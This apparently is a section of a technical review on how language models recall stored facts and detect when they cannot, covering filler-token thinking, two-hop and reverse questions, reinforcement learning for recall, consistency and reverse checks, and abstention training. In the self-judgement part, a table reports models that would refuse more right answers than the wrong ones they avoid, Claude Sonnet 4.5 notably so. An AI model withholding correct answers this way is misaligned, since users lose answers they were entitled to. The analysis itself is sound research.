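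The researchers conclude that thinking mostly helps a model find a fact it has already stored. Thinking could also help by making a model's answers more varied, so that one is right by luck. They ruled this out as the main cause for the models trained to think, because those models' answers to the same question became more consistent. The contrast between encoded and missing facts may still overstate how much of the benefit comes from finding stored facts. A model has to pass four questions to count as knowing a fact. It may have failed only one of them for an encoded fact, but it probably failed all four for a fact it never stored, so thinking had more failures to correct.

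### Extra computation and related facts

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested two explanations for why thinking helps with simple questions. The first is that each extra token gives the network another pass through its layers, regardless of the token's content. They replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original text. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with the repeated sentence. On EntityQuestions, which asks about single facts in fixed wordings, it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%.

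Writing "Let me think" only once helped less than repeating it, so the benefit didn't come just from switching to thinking mode. For example, the model gave the wrong year for Mary Engle Pennington's entry into the National Inventors Hall of Fame when it answered at once or after writing the sentence once. It gave the right year, 2018, after repeating the sentence many times. More filler helped only up to a point, about 2,000 tokens on SimpleQA-Verified, and no amount matched real thinking.

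The second explanation is that related facts prime the answer. The researchers extracted the facts the model had mentioned while thinking and removed any that revealed the answer. They put the rest in the prompt and switched thinking off. These facts helped the model more than meaningless text of similar length did. Without thinking, the model named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. It correctly named Birendra when the prompt included a list of the earlier kings, but named the seventh king when meaningless text replaced the list.

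The model writes these related facts itself, and some of them are false. Gekhman and colleagues used a search engine to check every fact in 100 attempts at each question.

| Facts stated while thinking | Final answer right, SimpleQA-Verified | Final answer right, EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All true | 41.4% | 71.1% |
| At least one false | 26.4% | 32.2% |

Hard questions could produce both the false facts and the wrong answers, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. They still found fewer right answers after false facts. To measure this, they fitted a line through the success rates for each question, and its slope was about 0.85 instead of 1. Random variation in those rates would also lower the slope, so the evidence that false facts cause wrong answers is weaker than it appears from the table.

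Keeping only attempts with no false facts would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. But this selection relies on a search engine, which could often have found the answer directly.

### Turning a hard question into direct ones

The content of the thinking matters more for two-hop questions, which require looking up one fact to find another. A model asked for the capital of the state that contains Chicago may answer "Chicago" if it responds immediately. If it first writes "Chicago is in Illinois", it only has to complete "The capital of Illinois is", which resembles its training text. "Illinois" also enters the network at the first layer, so every layer is available for the second look-up.

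If a model gets each step of a two-step question right 95% of the time, independently, it answers about 90% of such questions correctly. An error in the first step carries over to the second. Asked for the capital of the state Chicago is in, a model that writes "Chicago is in Indiana" will probably answer "Indianapolis", and the written steps may make that answer look more trustworthy.

In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small Qwen2.5 models on two versions of a two-hop test. Models trained to write out the steps answered 54.8% and 43.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 33.5% and 31.9% for models trained to answer directly. The researchers also built a model that writes short thoughts while it reads the question and feeds them back into an early layer. This model was as accurate as the one that wrote its steps after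 the question, and about 1.2 times as fast. The result fits the explanation that a two-hop question becomes easier once the bridge entity is available to the early layers.

A model can also turn a reverse question into direct ones by listing candidates and checking each. Suppose it has to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son and guesses that he is a famous actor:

| Candidate | Answer to "Who is his mother?" | Match? |
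|---|---|---|
| Tom Hanks | Janet Frager | No |
| Leonardo DiCaprio | Irmelin Indenbirken | No |
| Tom Cruise | Mary Lee Pfeiffer | Yes |

The model finds the answer without a link from Pfeiffer to Cruise, but only if Cruise is on the list. If the model lists him 60% of the time and recalls his mother in 90% of those cases, it succeeds 54% of the time. A question that says the son is an actor makes a short list much more likely to include him. If no candidate matches, the model also has a clear reason to answer "I don't know."

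In *Thinking to Recall*, the models often listed candidate answers while thinking. That may be how GPT-5 nearly closed its gap on reverse questions, but WikiProfile grades only the final answers, so its results can't confirm this.

### Training a model to recall

Reinforcement learning can make a stored answer easier to produce. The model answers each training question several times, and training raises the probability of the answers that a grader accepts. *Beyond Reasoning* did this with three models of seven or eight billion parameters, which had to answer without thinking. The researchers removed every test question about a fact that appeared in training. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

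| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5% | 69.9% |
| Natural Questions | 30.2% | 46.4% |
| PopQA | 23.5% | 31.4% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% | 4.7% |

Across the three models and all four tests, training raised accuracy by an average of about 27% relative to its starting level, or about 36% without SimpleQA. Training mostly made the models more likely to give answers they already produced occasionally. It fixed about half of the errors when the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of 128 earlier samples, compared with 6 to 13% when it had never appeared. With 256 attempts per question, the untrained models found almost as many right answers as the trained ones.

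Taking the most common of 32 answers from a model before reinforcement learning barely helped, because a majority vote can't select a right answer that is rarer than a wrong one. Reinforcement learning can make the right answer more common, as long as it sometimes appears during training. The most useful training questions were those whose answer had never appeared in 128 samples. They made up about 18% of the data, but training on them alone gave about 83% of the full gain. On SimpleQA, right answers were probably too rare for reinforcement learning to work.

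In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) used the same approach to train a model's thinking. After training on TriviaQA, GPT-OSS-20B improved from 60.1% to 70.0% on that test and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions. On HotpotQA, which needs more than one fact, it rose only from 25.5% to 27.6%. The thinking didn't look any better to the researchers, and the trained model often just reached the right answer sooner. Both studies used standard question sets, so they don't show how much this training helps with reverse questions.

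When a model reasons before answering, rewarding only the final answer also reinforces any false statements in the reasoning. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, give the example of a model that claims Mount Everest is in Arizona, corrects itself, and is rewarded for a correct final answer. They collected false statements from six models' rewarded responses and turned them into multiple-choice questions. Over the rest of training, the models became 4.8 percentage points more likely to choose the false statement, compared with 0.2 points for false statements about questions outside the training set.

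The models memorised statements they had retracted almost as strongly as ones they hadn't. They also became about 7% less likely to abstain on those facts. A model that chooses a false statement from a list wouldn't necessarily write it unprompted, but the false statements also became more probable in a separate test without options. Training for better recall can therefore teach a model new false statements and leave it with less doubt about them.

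### Searching instead of recalling

Search and retrieval put a relevant document in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to recall the fact. It can use a page that mentions both Pfeiffer and Cruise to answer the question in either direction. *NanoKnow* (2026) gave small models passages from their own training text and found large gains in accuracy at every size. The gains show how much the models had failed to store or recall from those passages.

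In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) asked models to guess how confident climate scientists were in statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%, but this may overstate the benefit of search, because the reports print the confidence level after each statement and the model may simply have found it there. Allowing Gemini 2.5 Flash up to 384 tokens of thinking increased its overestimate of the scientists' confidence from 6% to 21%. The task did not measure how sure a model is of its own answer, but the result is a reason not to assume that more thinking brings more doubt.

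A model that searches only when its confidence is low has to detect when it can't recall a fact. If it gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.9 as the capital of Illinois, it will probably answer without searching. A model that skips thinking to save time also has to predict when direct recall will fail. In the strongest models on WikiProfile, 10 to 20% of facts were accessible only with thinking. Searching or thinking every time avoids the need to detect these failures but makes every answer slower and more expensive.

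### Checking whether answers agree

The simplest way to detect doubt is to ask the same question several times. This catches errors that vary from one attempt to the next but misses a wrong answer that the model keeps repeating. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that common detection methods track how consistent an answer is more closely than whether it is correct.

The check also rejects right answers that the model gives only some of the time. In the test by Kalai and colleagues, models answered twice and abstained if the two answers differed. The models' scores imply that, per 100 questions, Gemini 3 Pro avoided about 19 wrong answers and lost 10 right ones, while Claude Opus 4.5 avoided about 10 wrong answers and lost 3 right ones.

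A second model can catch some of the errors a model repeats, because different models seldom repeat the same error. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first model's answer, then trained a classifier on the second model's internal activity. They combined the classifier's score with the score from a similar classifier for the first model.

| AUROC on repeated errors | First model only | Both models |
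|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on the same question set | 0.75–0.86 | 0.81–0.93 |
| Tested on a different question set | 0.69–0.79 | 0.79–0.88 |

Part of this gain may come from the second model storing more facts. When Qwen2.5 72B checked the answers of Qwen2.5 7B, the best combination used none of the smaller model's activity. But a Llama model with only three billion parameters also raised the AUROC slightly, from 0.825 to 0.845. The threshold the developer sets determines how many right answers such a check rejects.

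### Asking about the fact in both directions

Another check, from *InterrogateLLM* (2024), is to give a model's answer to the same model or a different one, ask it to reconstruct the question, and compare the reconstruction with the original. A mismatch suggests that the answer is wrong.

The reversal curse makes this check unreliable for direct questions but useful for reverse ones:

| Original question | Model's answer | Question for the check | Likely outcome |
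|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Tom Cruise's mother? | Mary Lee Pfeiffer (right) | Who is her son? | The model fails, and the check rejects a right answer |
| Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son? | Tom Hanks (wrong) | Who is his mother? | The model names someone else, and the check catches the error |
| Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son? | Tom Cruise (right) | Who is his mother? | The model names Pfeiffer, and the check accepts the answer |

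For reverse questions, the check can catch an error even if the model repeats it every time, because the check uses a link that training strengthened. It could also expose some shortcuts on two-hop questions. If a model says that the capital of the state containing Chicago is Chicago, asking it for the capital of Illinois should reveal the conflict.

For direct questions, a reverse check can reject a large share of right answers. In the celebrity test by Berglund and colleagues, GPT-4 named the child for only 33% of the pairs in which it had named the parent, so a check that required the child's name would have rejected about two-thirds of those right answers. The share should be lower for newer models. GPT-5's results on WikiProfile imply that, without thinking, it would fail the reverse test on at least 11% of the encoded facts it recalled in the direct order.

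A better rule would be to treat a mismatch as evidence of an error only when the check runs in the direction more common in the training text. A model can sometimes guess that direction, since text about a celebrity usually names the celebrity first. The check also has to allow for several right answers. Many people were born in Syracuse, so if a model is asked who was born there and names someone other than Tom Cruise, that doesn't show that it gave the wrong birthplace for him.

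### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also train the model itself to say "I don't know". Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared this with a separate selector that decides whether to show an answer. They trained Qwen3 14B with a reward based on a confidence target $\tau$:

$$R = c - \tau a$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and $a$ is 1 for any answer and 0 for an abstention. With a target of 0.75, a right answer scores 0.25, a wrong one scores −0.75, and an abstention scores 0. This rescales the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose.

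The selector was a copy of the model with a small set of added weights. The researchers trained it on 8,000 answers to predict which were right. They compared it with a filter that used the original model's P(True), recalibrated on separate questions. From their coverage and error rates, one can work out how many right and wrong answers each method gives per 100 questions, averaged over targets of 0.65 and 0.85:

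| Method | TriviaQA right | TriviaQA wrong | Natural Questions right | Natural Questions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that states the target | 45.3 | 34.1 | 14.8 | 42.3 |
| Trained to abstain | 21.5 | 6.1 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| P(True) filter | 15.6 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 6.8 |
| Learned selector | 26.4 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 4.1 |

On TriviaQA, the model trained to abstain gave 28 fewer wrong answers than the untrained model but also 24 fewer right ones. The selector let through about as many errors as the P(True) filter while keeping 11 more right answers. On Natural Questions, which the researchers didn't use for training, every method scored worse than always abstaining would have. The automatic grading marked some valid answers as wrong, so these figures make the methods look somewhat worse than they are. Abstention training results also varied widely between runs.

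In an earlier experiment, Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3 14B with either binary rewards or penalties for errors, then scored both versions with penalties. The version trained with binary rewards averaged −0.13 on TriviaQA and −0.35 on Natural Questions, while the version trained with penalties averaged 0.03 and −0.04. These results support the claim that binary rewards teach a model to answer too readily, although they didn't test reverse questions separately.

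Penalties work less well on repeated errors. This kind of training samples several responses to a question and strengthens those that score above the others. If eight sampled responses are all "Chicago", each loses 0.75, so none scores above the rest and the model learns nothing from the question. If one is "I don't know", it scores 0.75 above the others, and training makes abstaining more likely. The method can therefore teach a model to abstain only on questions where it already abstains occasionally. It should work better for spread errors, where occasional abstentions are more likely, than for a wrong answer the model gives every time.

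Trained abstention may also generalise poorly across subjects, and later fine-tuning can erode it, according to earlier findings cited in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026). Some successes involve only questions that the available information can't settle. *Abstain-R1* (2026), for example, describes a three-billion-parameter model trained to decline such questions and explain what is missing. A model could learn this skill and still answer "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" wrongly, because that question is complete and has an answer.

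### Using the model's own judgement

A developer could instead ask the model whether it knows the answer and have it abstain if it says no. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answers. Their results show what would happen per 100 questions if each model abstained whenever it said no:

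| Model | Right answers refused | Wrong answers avoided | Wrong answers still given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.8 | 0.8 | 6.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.6 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3 | 37.5 | 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B after training | 11.6 | 20.8 | 18.5 |

All three commercial models would withhold more right answers than wrong ones. Claude would avoid almost half of its errors, but it would withhold more than four right answers for each error avoided. This makes sense only where a wrong answer does much more harm than a refusal.

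The last row shows the effect of training Qwen to judge itself. Park and colleagues made many slightly altered copies of the model, scored how well each copy's judgements matched its answers, and moved the weights towards the best copies. They also rewarded right answers, so that the model couldn't score well by answering wrongly and admitting ignorance. The trained model was better at judging what it knew, and would withhold fewer than half as many right answers as before. But it also said yes more often, so more of its wrong answers would get through.

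The skill carried over to new facts. The researchers taught a smaller Qwen model about invented events, then trained it to judge its own knowledge using only ordinary trivia. It also became better at judging what it knew about the invented events, and its score rose from 0.20 to 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is moderate. This suggests that the model learned more than which topics tend to be familiar. But the *Feeling of Knowing* study found that learning new facts can weaken such judgements.

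A separate classifier can also use the signals inside the network to overrule the model's decision about whether to answer. It should mainly catch errors about unfamiliar names, since the signals are much weaker for errors that come from a familiar association. Catching those errors too would mean withholding many right answers about the same subjects.

When a warning wrongly flags a correct answer, the user loses that answer if the system abstains, but usually loses only some time if it searches or reasons for longer. Developers can therefore use a more sensitive warning when it leads to a search or more reasoning. Neither response helps when the model gives no sign of doubt.
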